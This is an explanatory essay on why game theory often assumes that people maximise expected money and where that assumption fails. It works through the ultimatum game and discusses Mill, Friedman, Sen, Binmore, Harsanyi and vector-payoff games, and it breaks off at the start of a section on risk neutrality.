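# The assumption that people maximise money: why game theory uses it and where it fails

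## What does it mean to assume that people maximise money?

The money-maximising assumption is that each agent, whether a person or a firm, chooses whatever brings it the most money. When the result of a choice is uncertain, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected money, the average of the possible sums weighted by their probabilities. Economists use the assumption in models of bargaining, auctions, contracts and competition between firms. They often make it without saying so, by using sums of money as the players' payoffs.

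Many of those models belong to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general form in 1944. The theory assumes that people's preferences are consistent and, for most purposes, that they extend to gambles in an orderly way. This is a much weaker assumption than that people pursue money. Whoever applies the theory has to specify what people prefer. So when a prediction fails, the theory may be wrong, or only the guess that people wanted money, and it takes some care to tell which.

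### A game with three endings

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every possible ending. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player will do at every point where she might have to choose, including points that play may never reach. A payoff is a number that shows where an ending stands in that player's own ranking. The ending may bring money, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that it may also mean winning or feeling guilt. The analysis uses only the player's evaluation of the ending.

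The ultimatum game is a standard example. One person, the proposer, suggests how to divide a known sum of money with a second person, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed; if she rejects, both get nothing. *Testing game theory* (Weibull 2000) uses a miniature version. If the sum is 100 dollars, the proposer can offer an equal split, which the responder must accept, or he can offer to keep 90 and give her 10, which she may accept or reject.

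Each player has two strategies. The proposer can offer 50/50 or 90/10, and the responder can accept or reject 90/10 if it is offered. The game can end in an equal split, an accepted 90/10 split, or a rejected 90/10 split.

### Four assumptions, from weak to strong

Between "people have preferences" and "people maximise expected money" lie four separate assumptions, each of which builds on the one before:

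1. The player's preferences are consistent.
2. One number for each ending represents those preferences, including preferences among gambles.
3. That number depends only on the player's own money, and more money means a higher number.
4. The number rises in a straight line with money.

A player's preferences are **consistent** if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if the player can compare any two endings, ranking one above the other or both equal. They are transitive if the comparisons never run in a circle. Suppose the responder prefers the equal split to a rejection, and a rejection to the accepted 90/10 split. If her preferences are transitive, she also prefers the equal split to the accepted 90/10 split.

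*Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the usual defence of transitivity, the money pump. Someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, yet strictly prefers A to C, will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to trade C for A. She then has A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle. Completeness is harder to defend. It seems reasonable to expect an investor to compare any two portfolios, but less reasonable to expect anyone to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

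When there are finitely many endings, a person's preferences can be represented by numbers, with higher numbers for preferred endings, if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Economists call these numbers utilities, and at this stage only their order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of three ranked items, which can be assigned 3, 2 and 1 or, just as correctly, 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. Utility in this sense records an ending's place in a ranking. It is not pleasure or usefulness, and nobody seeks it as they might seek health or a faster car.

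The second assumption, **expected utility**, adds a measure of how strong a preference is. Numbers that record only the order of preferences are not enough to compare gambles. For example, a fair coin flip between endings numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between endings numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Relabelling the 5 as a 10 keeps the endings in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

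Von Neumann and Morgenstern's remedy was to use gambles as the measuring device. Suppose the proposer likes the accepted 90/10 split best and a rejection least, with the equal split between them. Give the best ending the number 1 and the worst the number 0. Then find the chance of acceptance at which he would be indifferent between risking the 90/10 offer and taking the equal split for certain. If that chance is 3/4, the equal split has utility 3/4, because

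¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size of a thermometer. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 for rejection, equal split and accepted 90/10 would do as well, since 4 lies three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. The relative size of the gaps, however, is no longer arbitrary. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few further conditions. The main condition is independence, which means that a player who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble. A player whose preferences meet these conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible endings, weighted by their probabilities.

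This construction does not make one person's utilities comparable with another's. If the equal split has utility 3/4 for both players, they do not necessarily gain equally from it, and adding the two utilities is meaningless without a further assumption.

**Own money only** is the third assumption and the first to involve money. Under the first two, the proposer's 3/4 could have come from any motive, such as caution, a taste for fair division or a fear of being turned down. The third requires his utility to be an increasing function *u*(*m*) of *m*, the dollars he himself receives. Two endings that pay him the same must therefore be equally good to him, whatever the other player gets and however the ending came about. This rules out Weibull's example of a person who may not want to accept stolen money, or money from someone who has harmed others, even though the notes are worth the same.

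The last assumption, **linearity**, is that the utility function has the form *u*(*m*) = *a* + *bm*, with *b* positive. Each extra dollar then adds the same amount of utility, so ranking gambles by expected utility gives the same order as ranking them by expected money. A person with this utility function is risk neutral, meaning they are indifferent between a gamble and a sure sum equal to its expected money value.

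The last two assumptions can lead to different choices when the proposer is unsure whether the responder will accept. A risk-neutral proposer offers 90/10 whenever the chance of acceptance times 90 exceeds 50, which requires a chance above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. The man who held out for a 3/4 chance may also care only about his own dollars, but he is cautious with them. If both believe that the responder will accept 90/10 with a probability of 65 per cent, the risk-neutral proposer offers it, for an average of 58.50 dollars, and the cautious one offers the equal split.

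Game theory assumes only that players have consistent preferences and maximise expected utility. Weibull notes that some analyses don't need expected utility, because a ranking of the possible courses of play is enough, and calls a game specified this way an ordinal game. Numbers that measure strength of preference are needed when players randomise between strategies or are uncertain what the others will do.

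### The solution when payoffs are dollars

Let both players care only about their own money. In each cell below, the proposer's dollars come first and the responder's second.

| | Responder would accept 90/10 | Responder would reject 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer offers 50/50** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| **Proposer offers 90/10** | 90, 10 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Two of the four cells are Nash equilibria. The first is "offer 90/10, accept", where the proposer would drop from 90 to 50 by switching, and the responder from 10 to 0. The second is "offer 50/50, reject". The proposer would drop from 50 to 0 by switching, because the responder would reject 90/10. The responder would gain nothing by switching, because she never receives the 90/10 offer she plans to reject.

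That second equilibrium is flawed because it rests on a threat that the responder would not want to carry out, since when she decided she would be choosing between 10 dollars and nothing. The Nash test does not detect this because it counts only what players lose along the path they actually follow.

Backward induction corrects this omission by starting from the last decision and working towards the first. If the proposer has offered 90/10, the responder compares 10 with 0 and accepts. The proposer foresees this, compares 90 with 50, and offers 90/10. This gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that is also an equilibrium in every later part of the game that can be played on its own. Here the only such part is the responder's decision, and the plan to reject is not an equilibrium there because accepting gives the responder more money. With money as the payoff, the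 only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for the proposer to offer 90/10 and the responder to accept.

### Why a table of dollars is not yet a game

The solution treated the dollar figures as payoffs, which assumes that each player ranks the endings by how much he or she is paid. Weibull's terminology separates money from preferences. The tree of moves, with what each player knows at each point, is a *game form*. A game form together with the material consequences of each course of play, usually sums of money, is a *game protocol*. A protocol becomes a *game* only when the players' preferences over those courses of play are added. An experimenter who explains the rules to two strangers and puts 100 dollars on the table has therefore set up a protocol, and which game the strangers are playing depends on their preferences.

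Suppose that the proposer still ranks the endings by his own money, while the responder puts the equal split first, the rejection second and the accepted 90/10 split last. She would give up 10 dollars rather than agree to that division. Writing 3 for a player's best ending, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the worst gives this table:

| | Responder would accept 90/10 | Responder would reject 90/10 |
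|---|---|---|
| **Proposer offers 50/50** | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Proposer offers 90/10** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

We can work backwards again. The responder now rejects 90/10, because rejecting is worth 2 to her and accepting is worth 1. The proposer therefore has to choose between the equal split and a rejection, so he offers the equal split. The rules and the dollars are the same as before, but the equilibrium has moved from 90/10 to 50/50. This pair of strategies rested on an empty threat when payoffs were dollars, but this responder would carry out the threat.

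An observer who sees the equal split and treats the dollars as payoffs will conclude that the players have violated subgame perfection. Weibull replies that, for players with these preferences, the equal split is evidence for subgame perfection. Early experimenters did treat dollars as payoffs, and many real proposers offered sizeable shares while many responders rejected small ones.

If ties are excluded, each player can rank the three endings in six ways, so this protocol allows 6 × 6 = 36 different ordinal games. Assuming that both players rank the endings by their own money selects one of them. Backward induction leads to the equal split in eighteen of the 36 games, to an accepted 90/10 offer in nine, and to a rejected one in nine. These counts don't indicate how common each type of player is, and some of the rankings are odd (a proposer who most wants to be rejected, for instance). Still,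 all three endings remain possible if we assume only that preferences are consistent, so a definite prediction also requires some claim about what the players want.

The prediction also depends on an assumption about what the players know. In the second game, the proposer offers an equal split because he knows the responder would reject a 90/10 split. If he wrongly assumes that the responder maximises money, he offers 90/10 and gets nothing, even though his preferences are consistent and he acts on them.

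### Selfishness and rationality

People often treat "maximises money", "is selfish" and "is rational" as three names for one thing. They come apart easily.

Economists call people rational if their preferences are consistent with one another and their choices follow from those preferences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, gives the example of Peter, who would rather have a side serving of mouse droppings than carrots. Under the model, this preference is not irrational by itself, but it becomes so if Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. By the same standard, the responder who turns down 10 dollars is as rational as the one who takes it, provided that she really does rank the rejection higher. Gintis (2005) relies on this broad sense when he argues that experiments on games do not refute the rational actor model, since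 the model has individuals maximise some objective within their constraints, and the objective need not be money.

Selfishness concerns whose interests a person serves, which is a separate question from whether they maximise money. A responder who gives every dollar she receives to a famine charity will accept the 90/10 offer, since 10 dollars buys more food than nothing. She makes the same choices as someone who wants the money for herself. Another responder may reject the offer purely out of spite, because she enjoys seeing the proposer lose 90 dollars. She does not maximise money, but few people would call her unselfish. A selfish person may also turn down a better-paid job because he likes his afternoons free.

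Players can also be in conflict without being selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogota. An aid agency gives most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. The encyclopedia calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The saints are in conflict because they want to help different children, though neither wants anything for herself.

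Money-maximising also differs from utility-maximising in that observation can refute it. Many economists follow Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed defining utility through choice, so that an agent's utility is whatever her behaviour consistently tends to bring about. On that reading, "people maximise utility" is true by definition, and the responder who rejects 10 dollars has shown what she prefers. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, so someone can misjudge her situation and choose against her own ranking. On either reading, the responder's refusal counts against the claim that she maximises money in this protocol, and game theory can accommodate it by changing one number in the payoff table.

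## Why do economists start from money?

If changing one number in the payoff table is enough to accommodate the responder's refusal, economists could leave the payoffs blank and fill them in after seeing what people want. They have given several reasons for starting with money instead. Some support money in particular, while others support only committing to something definite beforehand.

### Studying one motive at a time

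John Stuart Mill gave the oldest defence in an 1836 essay, which he later reprinted in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*. He wrote that political economy considers a person only as a being who desires wealth and can judge how to obtain it. It leaves out all other motives except dislike of work and the desire to enjoy expensive things now, because these two always hold back the pursuit of wealth. But he wrote that no political economist "was ever so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus ...".

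Mill modelled his method on astronomy. A planet's path depends on a pull towards the sun and on the planet's own motion along a tangent, and astronomers had to know the law of each before they could explain the orbit. Mill thought that students of human conduct should likewise work out what people would do if wealth were their only aim, and then correct the answer for whatever other motives interfere in the case at hand. He applied the method only to the parts of life in which wealth is "the main and acknowledged end". He argued that treating the main end there as the only one comes nearer the truth than any equally simple hypothesis.

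On Mill's method, solving the ultimatum game as if players cared only about dollars is just the first step. The second is to allow for resentment, fairness or whatever else moves the responder. The method is weakest here, because Mill gave no rule for combining motives like the known rule for combining the two influences on a planet. Knowing that the responder wants money and resents a mean offer does not tell us whether she will take 10 dollars. To predict that, we need the strength of both motives on a common scale, which already amounts to a richer utility function.

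Mill reasoned from assumptions partly because experiments are seldom possible in the moral sciences. Economists can now easily run experiments on small games, so they can measure how far people depart from the assumptions instead of guessing. Mill also regretted that no treatise stated its definition of man on the first page, as Euclid defines a line, because readers would then be less likely to forget that it was an assumption. Economists who write dollars into a payoff table without comment have forgotten that they are assuming people maximise money.

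Economists also assumed self-interest because they wanted to know whether selfish behaviour could serve the general good. *Rational Fools* (Amartya Sen, 1977) begins with Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 built his economics on the premise that people act from self-interest alone. Edgeworth thought most people around him were impure egoists, but he and his contemporaries were debating this question, and to answer it they had to imagine selfish people. He showed that, under certain general assumptions, self-interested people who trade in a competitive market reach an outcome that no group of them could improve on by trading among themselves instead. Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn gave a similar reason for writing their treatise on markets. They thought most people would expect an economy driven by greed to end in chaos, so it was worth finding out whether order was possible. Edgeworth's result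 holds whether or not anyone is selfish. For the same reason, as Sen points out, the inquiry doesn't depend on whether the selfish agent is realistic, and a theorem of this kind is no evidence that people are selfish.

### Friedman's "as if"

Mill wanted to correct a false assumption, but Milton Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that an assumption can be false as long as the theory's predictions are good enough. Every theory leaves things out. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include even the colour of the traders' eyes, and we can only learn that eye colour matters less than costs by checking which of them improves the predictions. So for Friedman, an assumption is realistic enough if the theory that uses it predicts well enough.

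Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges every angle exactly and calculates instantly, though nobody believes he does. We trust the prediction because a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert. Friedman held that firms likewise behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products, and expanded each activity until the last unit added as much to cost as to revenue. He argued that firms which do otherwise tend not to survive, and that economists had used the hypothesis many times without seeing it contradicted, though he conceded that this second kind of evidence is extremely hard to document. He gave little weight to businessmen's own accounts of how they set prices, and compared asking them to asking octogenarians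 why they have lived so long.

Friedman's argument supports the money assumption less than people often suppose. In a footnote he remarked that ranking gambles by expected money is perhaps more applicable to firms than to individuals, so his essay gives little support to a claim about a responder with 10 dollars in front of her. His test also gives no theory special treatment. Sugden (1991) observes that, if theories are judged by their predictions, well-behaved preference orderings deserve no more respect than "animal spirits" unless they are simpler or have predicted better. The same applies to the assumption that people maximise money, and its poor predictions in the ultimatum game count against it there by Friedman's own standard.

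A harder problem arises when there is no record yet. Friedman discussed the formula for the distance a body falls in a given time,

*s* = ½*gt*²,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. The formula is exact in a vacuum. It works well for a compact ball that someone drops from a roof, and very badly for a feather. It also does worse for a ball falling from 30,000 feet than for the ball from the roof, although the air up there is thinner and the "assumption" of a vacuum is closer to the truth. Friedman concluded that a statement of where the formula works belongs to the hypothesis itself, and that experience has to fill it in.

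But a physicist knows why the feather is slow. The formula ignores air resistance, which depends on shape and speed as well as on pressure. Knowing this, she can predict that the formula will fail for a parachute without testing one. Someone who had only a list of the formula's past successes could not. Friedman granted that a more general theory, such as one that includes air resistance, is useful for marking the limits of a simple one. In economics, the counterpart of air resistance is whatever people care about besides money.

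One of Friedman's own cases supports this. He thought we could treat cigarette manufacturers as perfect competitors when predicting how a tax will affect the price of cigarettes. Doing the same under price control in the Second World War would have given the wrong prediction. Costs rose while prices stayed close to the legal maximum, so perfect competitors would have cut production, but the manufacturers increased it. Friedman thought each firm wanted to protect its market share and the prestige of its brand. He added that economists would doubtless have seen this in advance. Perhaps they would, but only by asking what the firms wanted, which means examining the assumption.

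The billiard player analogy has a further problem when applied to games. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, objects that "as if" then has to cover far more. Each player must act as if he were rational, as if he had considered the other's rationality, as if the other had considered his, and so on, with no account of how anyone manages it. A billiard player doesn't face this problem, because the balls do not try to anticipate him. An expert has also had thousands of shots in which to improve, whereas a responder in a one-off experiment makes a single decision.

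### A guess that can turn out wrong

Another defence of the assumption is that economists would need something to replace it. Roger Myerson, in *Value of Game Theory* (1992), accepts that people often violate the axioms of consistent choice, but argues that anyone who rejects rationality needs some other disciplined way of describing behaviour. Otherwise a social scientist could explain almost anything by calling the people involved inconsistent or ignorant.

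In Myerson's example, the seller in a sealed-bid auction changes the rules from first-price, where the winner pays her own bid, to second-price, where she pays the highest losing bid. A psychologist who explains behaviour by what people perceive will have trouble predicting the effect, because the bidder still types her bid at the same typewriter, on much the same sheet of paper. A model that gives the bidder an aim predicts the effect better. In the first-price auction, she gains nothing by winning if she bids everything the object is worth to her, so she bids less. In the second-price auction, her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she has no reason to bid less than the object is worth to her.

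This is a good argument for assuming that people have goals, but it does not show that the goal is money, which Myerson treats as a starting assumption to be revised. He discusses a game from Gordon Tullock in which a player chooses between an action that wins or loses 5 dollars and one that wins or loses 1 dollar, depending on what the opponent does. If both players are risk neutral, the opponent randomises 50-50 in equilibrium, so both actions bring the player zero dollars on average and he is indifferent between them. Tullock objected that a cautious player would strictly prefer to have only 1 dollar at stake. Myerson answers that this calls for a second model that includes risk aversion and is not an objection to game theory itself.

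If economists can add any motive after seeing a result, no result can count against the theory that people maximise utility. Hodgson distinguishes payoff maximisation, the pursuit of an explicit and usually monetary reward, from utility maximisation. Offered 10 dollars for certain or a 2 per cent chance of 1,000 dollars, some people take the 10 dollars, although the gamble is worth 20 dollars on average. Their choice refutes the claim that they maximise expected money, but not the claim that they maximise utility, because a defender can add a dislike of risk.

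Defenders of utility maximisation can explain even apparently inconsistent choices. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. These preferences appear to violate transitivity, but a defender can say that Z differed slightly between the last two comparisons, perhaps because the timing had changed or the person had learned something in between. Circumstances never repeat exactly, so this reply is always available. Hodgson concludes that no evidence could refute utility maximisation.

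That goes a little too far. An economist can say in advance which differences between options count. They might, for example, treat a ten-dollar note on Tuesday as the same option as one on Monday. Someone who then chose A over B, B over C and C over A would refute the theory. Sen says the consistency requirement has "surprising cutting power", though he thinks it is hard to test because people like variety and their tastes change over time. He expected a poll of economists to find some who call the theory unfalsifiable, some who call it falsifiable but so far unrefuted, and some who call it "patently false".

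Money avoids much of this trouble because the experimenter can count it before the game begins. If an economist predicts that the responder will accept 10 dollars and she rejects it, the prediction was wrong, and nobody can defend the prediction by reporting something new about her feelings. But being testable is no reason to keep a hypothesis that has failed. Hodgson thinks experiments have already refuted payoff maximisation, which leaves economists with one version of the assumption that is meaningful but false and another that is nearly empty.

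Economists can also state assumptions other than money-maximising in advance. Suppose an economist predicts that the responder will reject an offer whenever this costs the proposer at least five dollars for each dollar it costs her. Rejecting a 90/10 split costs him 90 dollars and her 10, or nine to one, so the economist predicts that she will reject it. Rejecting 80/20 costs him four dollars for each of hers, so the prediction is that she will accept. An experiment can refute this prediction as easily as the money-maximising one. The argument from discipline therefore supports fixing the payoffs before the experiment. It favours money only because money is the simplest payoff to fix, since it doesn't require choosing a number like five.

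### Payoffs as a record of choices

Some game theorists prefer to make no claim about motives. The most insistent is Ken Binmore, who treats payoffs as revealed preferences. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) examines this view mainly through the prisoner's dilemma, with "dove" as the cooperative move and "hawk" as the other. On Binmore's account, we find out what a player would do if he knew his opponent had chosen dove, and then what he would do if he knew she had chosen hawk. If he would play hawk both times, we assign larger payoffs to hawk. These payoffs only record what he would choose, so it is a mistake to say he plays hawk *because* they are larger. If a player does choose dove, Binmore says he could not have been in a prisoner's dilemma.

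On the same reading, the ultimatum experiments do not refute game theory, because a responder who turns down 10 dollars has only shown that rejecting had the higher payoff for her. But the theory then cannot predict what she will do until someone specifies how she ranks the outcomes. Binmore himself made this point about backward induction, writing that any behaviour in a finite game of perfect information is compatible with it "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the event".

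Lehtinen argues that choices in a game cannot define its payoffs, because no player can choose among all the outcomes. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who may accept or refuse. Darcy prefers acceptance to refusal, but he can never reveal this by choosing between them, because that choice is Elizabeth's.

In the ultimatum game, too, players' choices don't fully reveal their preferences over outcomes. The proposer never chooses between having a 90/10 offer accepted and having it rejected, and a responder who receives that offer never chooses between an equal split and a rejection. A proposer who offers 50/50 may like the equal split best, or he may want the 90 dollars but expect the responder to refuse a 90/10 offer. We can't tell which from his offer alone.

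Binmore could appeal to the choices players would make if they could choose directly between the game's outcomes. Lehtinen accepts this as an account of what payoffs mean. But nobody has observed those hypothetical choices, and revealed preference was attractive because it relied only on what can be observed.

Actual choices need interpreting too. In an example of Sen's, a person takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the apple when it is the only one in the bowl. Her choices look inconsistent, but Binmore replies that the options were badly described, since taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Lehtinen answers that only someone who already knows about table manners could have corrected the description, so describing the options requires a claim about what people care about. Lehtinen's objection seems decisive against the idea that choices alone can supply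 the payoffs. It doesn't affect the more modest idea, which hardly anyone disputes, that numbers can represent a consistent person's preferences whatever her motives are.

Binmore's case rests on experimental evidence as well as definitions. He suggests that subjects who have had time to learn a game end up "simply maximizing money", and his commentary *Economic man* appeals to an enormous volume of experimental data that critics would have to overturn. This is a claim about how people behave, so it could be false. As Lehtinen points out, it is also one psychological hypothesis competing with others, and a pure record of choices was supposed to make such hypotheses unnecessary.

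### One ranking for too many purposes

Sen objects to more than the assumption that people are selfish. If every choice reveals a preference, and utility is just a number representing preference, then an egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility, provided their choices are consistent. Sen calls this definitional egoism. It makes self-interest look universal, even though we have learned nothing about the three people.

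In Sen's view, the underlying fault is that economists give a person a single preference ordering and use it to represent his interests, his welfare, what he thinks ought to be done, and what he actually does. Sen wrote that a man who had no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

*Rational Fools* distinguishes sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's welfare affects his own. For example, a proposer may offer an equal split because the responder's disappointment would upset him. A person acts from commitment when he does what he thinks is right even though he expects to be worse off for it. A proposer acting from commitment would be happier with 90 dollars but offers an equal split because he believes he ought to share. The two proposers make the same offer, but an economist can infer only of the sympathetic one that the equal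 split left him better off than an accepted 90/10 split would have.

In *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) distinguishes sympathy from commitment by a person's reason for acting rather than by the welfare he expects. A proposer who shares out of commitment might therefore also enjoy sharing. On this version too, his offer alone does not show whether he acts from sympathy or commitment.

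Sen proposes replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. The proposer can rank the three endings by his own money, by how content each would leave him, and by how fair each is. A metaranking then ranks those three rankings. It might show that he would rather be guided by fairness than by money, even if he sometimes takes the money.

An economist who starts from money can accept that dollars are a poor measure of how well someone's life is going, and that the responder who refuses them need not be making a mistake. Predicting play requires only the ranking that governs a person's choices, and someone with commitments may have a consistent ranking. But the economist can then no longer infer that what people chose was best for them. Economists need that inference to treat a prediction about trade as evidence that its outcome is good.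 Commitments also make prediction somewhat harder. Someone who keeps promises may choose differently in two games with the same dollar payoffs if she made a promise in only one of them. A ranking fitted to her choices in the game without the promise will then predict the wrong move in the game with it.

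## How do money payoffs make an equilibrium easier to find?

To find a player's best reply to what the others do, an economist must know how that player ranks the outcomes, what the players believe about each other's rankings and, where chance is involved, how willing each is to take risks. She can work out nearly all of this from the sums at stake if she assumes that everyone maximises expected money, but she needs more information if she allows for promises, fairness or resentment.

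### One number for each outcome

In *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, Shapley (1956) analysed games whose payoffs are vectors rather than single numbers. Each vector lists amounts of different things, such as ships, men and money, whose relative values nobody knows. An outcome with more ships and more men is better than one with fewer of both. But if one outcome has more ships and the other more men, neither ranks above the other, so a player choosing between them has no definite best reply.

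The same thing can happen in the ultimatum game. Suppose the responder cares about her dollars and also about whether the two players end up with equal amounts, scored as 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Accepting the 90/10 offer gives her (10, 0), and rejecting it gives her (0, 1). Neither is better on both counts, so to predict her choice we need to know the weight she puts on equality, measured in dollars. If the weight is below 10, she accepts, and a proposer who wants money and knows her weight offers 90/10. If it is above 10, she rejects, so he offers the equal split.

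Shapley proved a general version of this dependence on weights. He mainly studied games in which one player wants more of every component and the other wants less. The equilibria of such a game are exactly the ordinary equilibria of the games in which each player multiplies the components by weights and adds them up. All the weights are positive if players switch strategy whenever they can gain on one component without losing on another. Some may be zero if players switch only when they gain on every component. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (2026) uses the same correspondence for any number of players.

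If the two players weight the components differently, both can gain from the same exchange. Suppose a ship is worth ten men to one commander and two men to his enemy. If the first commander takes a ship from the enemy and loses five men to him, the first is better off by the equivalent of five men and the enemy by three. Both are better off even though each side's gain in ships or men is the other's loss. This cannot happen when money is the only component and both players are risk neutral.

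An economist who doesn't know the weights can still look for all the equilibria that some set of weights would produce. According to a note in the published version, Shapley and Rigby (1959), finding them "may be extremely tedious" for a particular game, but they may be worth having because they limit the comparisons between components that are still needed.

Even known weights may not be enough to find the equilibrium if a player combines the components in a more complicated way than adding them up. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) describes a commuter who multiplies a score for speed by a score for comfort. One day's trip scores (0, 2) and the next day's (2, 0). If he judges each trip separately, both are worth 0, so the average is 0. If he averages the scores first, he gets (1, 1), which is worth 1. Which method is right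 depends on whether he cares about single trips or about his commute over the long run. When players average first, a game may have no equilibrium. A risk-neutral player with money payoffs gets the same answer with either method.

### What the players know about each other

Players also need to know one another's payoffs, or at least have beliefs about them. Myerson derives this requirement from the assumption that players are intelligent. If they understand the situation at least as well as the economist studying it, they know the economist's model, know that the others know it, and so on.

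This is plausible when the payoffs are sums of money that an experimenter has announced to everyone. Dubey and Sahi (2024) point out in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games* that many economic models have a step between outcomes and payoffs, which they call income. In Cournot's model of competing producers, income is money, and each firm's payoff rises linearly with it. Dubey and Sahi assume that everyone can observe the outcomes and any money that changes hands, even though each player's strategy is private. Players cannot directly observe how much a responder resents a low offer.

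Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two players whose tastes are private, so each knows their own payoffs but not the other's. Player 1 needs a belief about player 2's payoffs. His best choice also depends on what player 2 believes about his payoffs, on what player 2 thinks he believes about hers, and so on. Each further belief is a probability distribution over the beliefs one level down, so the model soon becomes unmanageable.

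Harsanyi ended the regress by adding a chance move at the start of the game. This move draws a *type* for each player, which fixes that player's payoffs and information, from a joint probability distribution that both players know. Each player sees only their own type. The players don't see everything chance has determined, but they know all the rules of this new game, so the standard methods apply. But the economist now has to supply the distribution. Myerson notes that, in principle, a large enough set of types can represent all the uncertainty players have about each other, but larger sets make the model much more complex.

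The ultimatum game shows how money payoffs make an equilibrium easier to find. Suppose the sum to divide is 1 and the smallest unit is 0.01. A responder who maximises money accepts any positive offer. If she rejects an offer of nothing, the proposer's best offer is 0.01. He only needs to know that she prefers more money to less.

Now suppose that the responder has a rejection threshold and turns down any offer below it. The proposer doesn't know her threshold, but he knows that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4. Her threshold is her type. An offer of *x*, up to 0.4, meets or exceeds the threshold with probability *x*/0.4, or 2.5*x*. The proposer keeps 1 − *x* if she accepts, so his expected money is

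2.5*x*(1 − *x*).

This expression rises until *x* reaches ½, so it is still rising at 0.4. Beyond 0.4 she accepts for certain, so he would only be giving money away.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's expected money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 25% | 0.225 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 0.400 |
| 0.30 | 75% | 0.525 |
| 0.40 | 100% | 0.600 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.500 |

A proposer who cares only about his own money therefore offers 0.4, forty times what he would offer a responder known to maximise money. An observer might take this for generosity. The best offer also depends on how thresholds are distributed. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same calculation would give ½.

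This is an easy case, because the responder sees the offer before she decides. She doesn't need to guess what the proposer wants, so the chain of beliefs stops after one step. If they had to choose simultaneously, her choice would depend on her beliefs about him as well.

Assuming that players want money removes their uncertainty about each other's aims, but they may still be uncertain about other things. In Harsanyi's example, two competing firms don't know each other's costs or financial resources. Each can be sure that its rival wants profit but still not know how much the rival would make at a given price.

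Weibull raises a harder problem, in which one player's tastes depend on the other's. Suppose a younger sibling admires an older one and always ranks the outcomes the same way, while the older one always wants to rank them differently. No pair of rankings satisfies both, so the economist may have no game to solve. The problem cannot arise if each sibling cares only about their own money.

### Solving the last stage first

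In a game with several stages, money payoffs let the economist solve the last stage once and reuse the answer. Suppose one player proposes how to divide 100 dollars. If the second player rejects the proposal, only 60 dollars remain, and she proposes how to divide them. If the first player rejects her proposal, both get nothing.

The last stage is an ultimatum game over 60 dollars. If both players maximise money, the second player keeps practically all of it. The economist can therefore replace the whole stage with its payoffs, 0 for the first player and 60 for the second. In the first stage, the second player then accepts 60 dollars or more, so the first player offers 60 and keeps 40.

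This shortcut works because the second player's payoffs don't depend on how the first player treated her earlier. He could have opened with any of 101 whole-dollar offers, from 0 to 100. Whichever one she rejected, the two players now have the same 60 dollars to divide, and each still wants as much money as possible. If she resents low offers, however, the payoffs in the last stage may be different after an offer of 5 dollars than after an offer of 55. The economist might then have to solve up to 101 last stages instead of one.

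Weibull calls the shortcut Kuhn's algorithm, after the mathematician Harold Kuhn, and warns that it is valid only if the substitution leaves the players' preferences unchanged. In his small ultimatum game, the responder's decision, considered outside the game, is a choice between receiving 10 dollars while a passive stranger receives 90, and both receiving nothing. Weibull guesses that most people would then take the 10 dollars, though many reject the same division when the stranger has proposed it.

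Backward induction can still handle such a responder, but the economist first has to write down the responder's preferences over complete courses of play, including how each decision came about. The economist can no longer solve a stage on its own and then replace it with its expected result. That shortcut requires people to play a stage the same way wherever it occurs, and to play the earlier stages the same way after the replacement. Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues (2002) found systematic violations of both conditions in bargaining experiments.

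### Averages in place of utility curves

Harsanyi noted that even if players can assume everyone prefers more money to less, they may not know how much risk another player would accept for a chance of more. Assuming risk neutrality removes this uncertainty.

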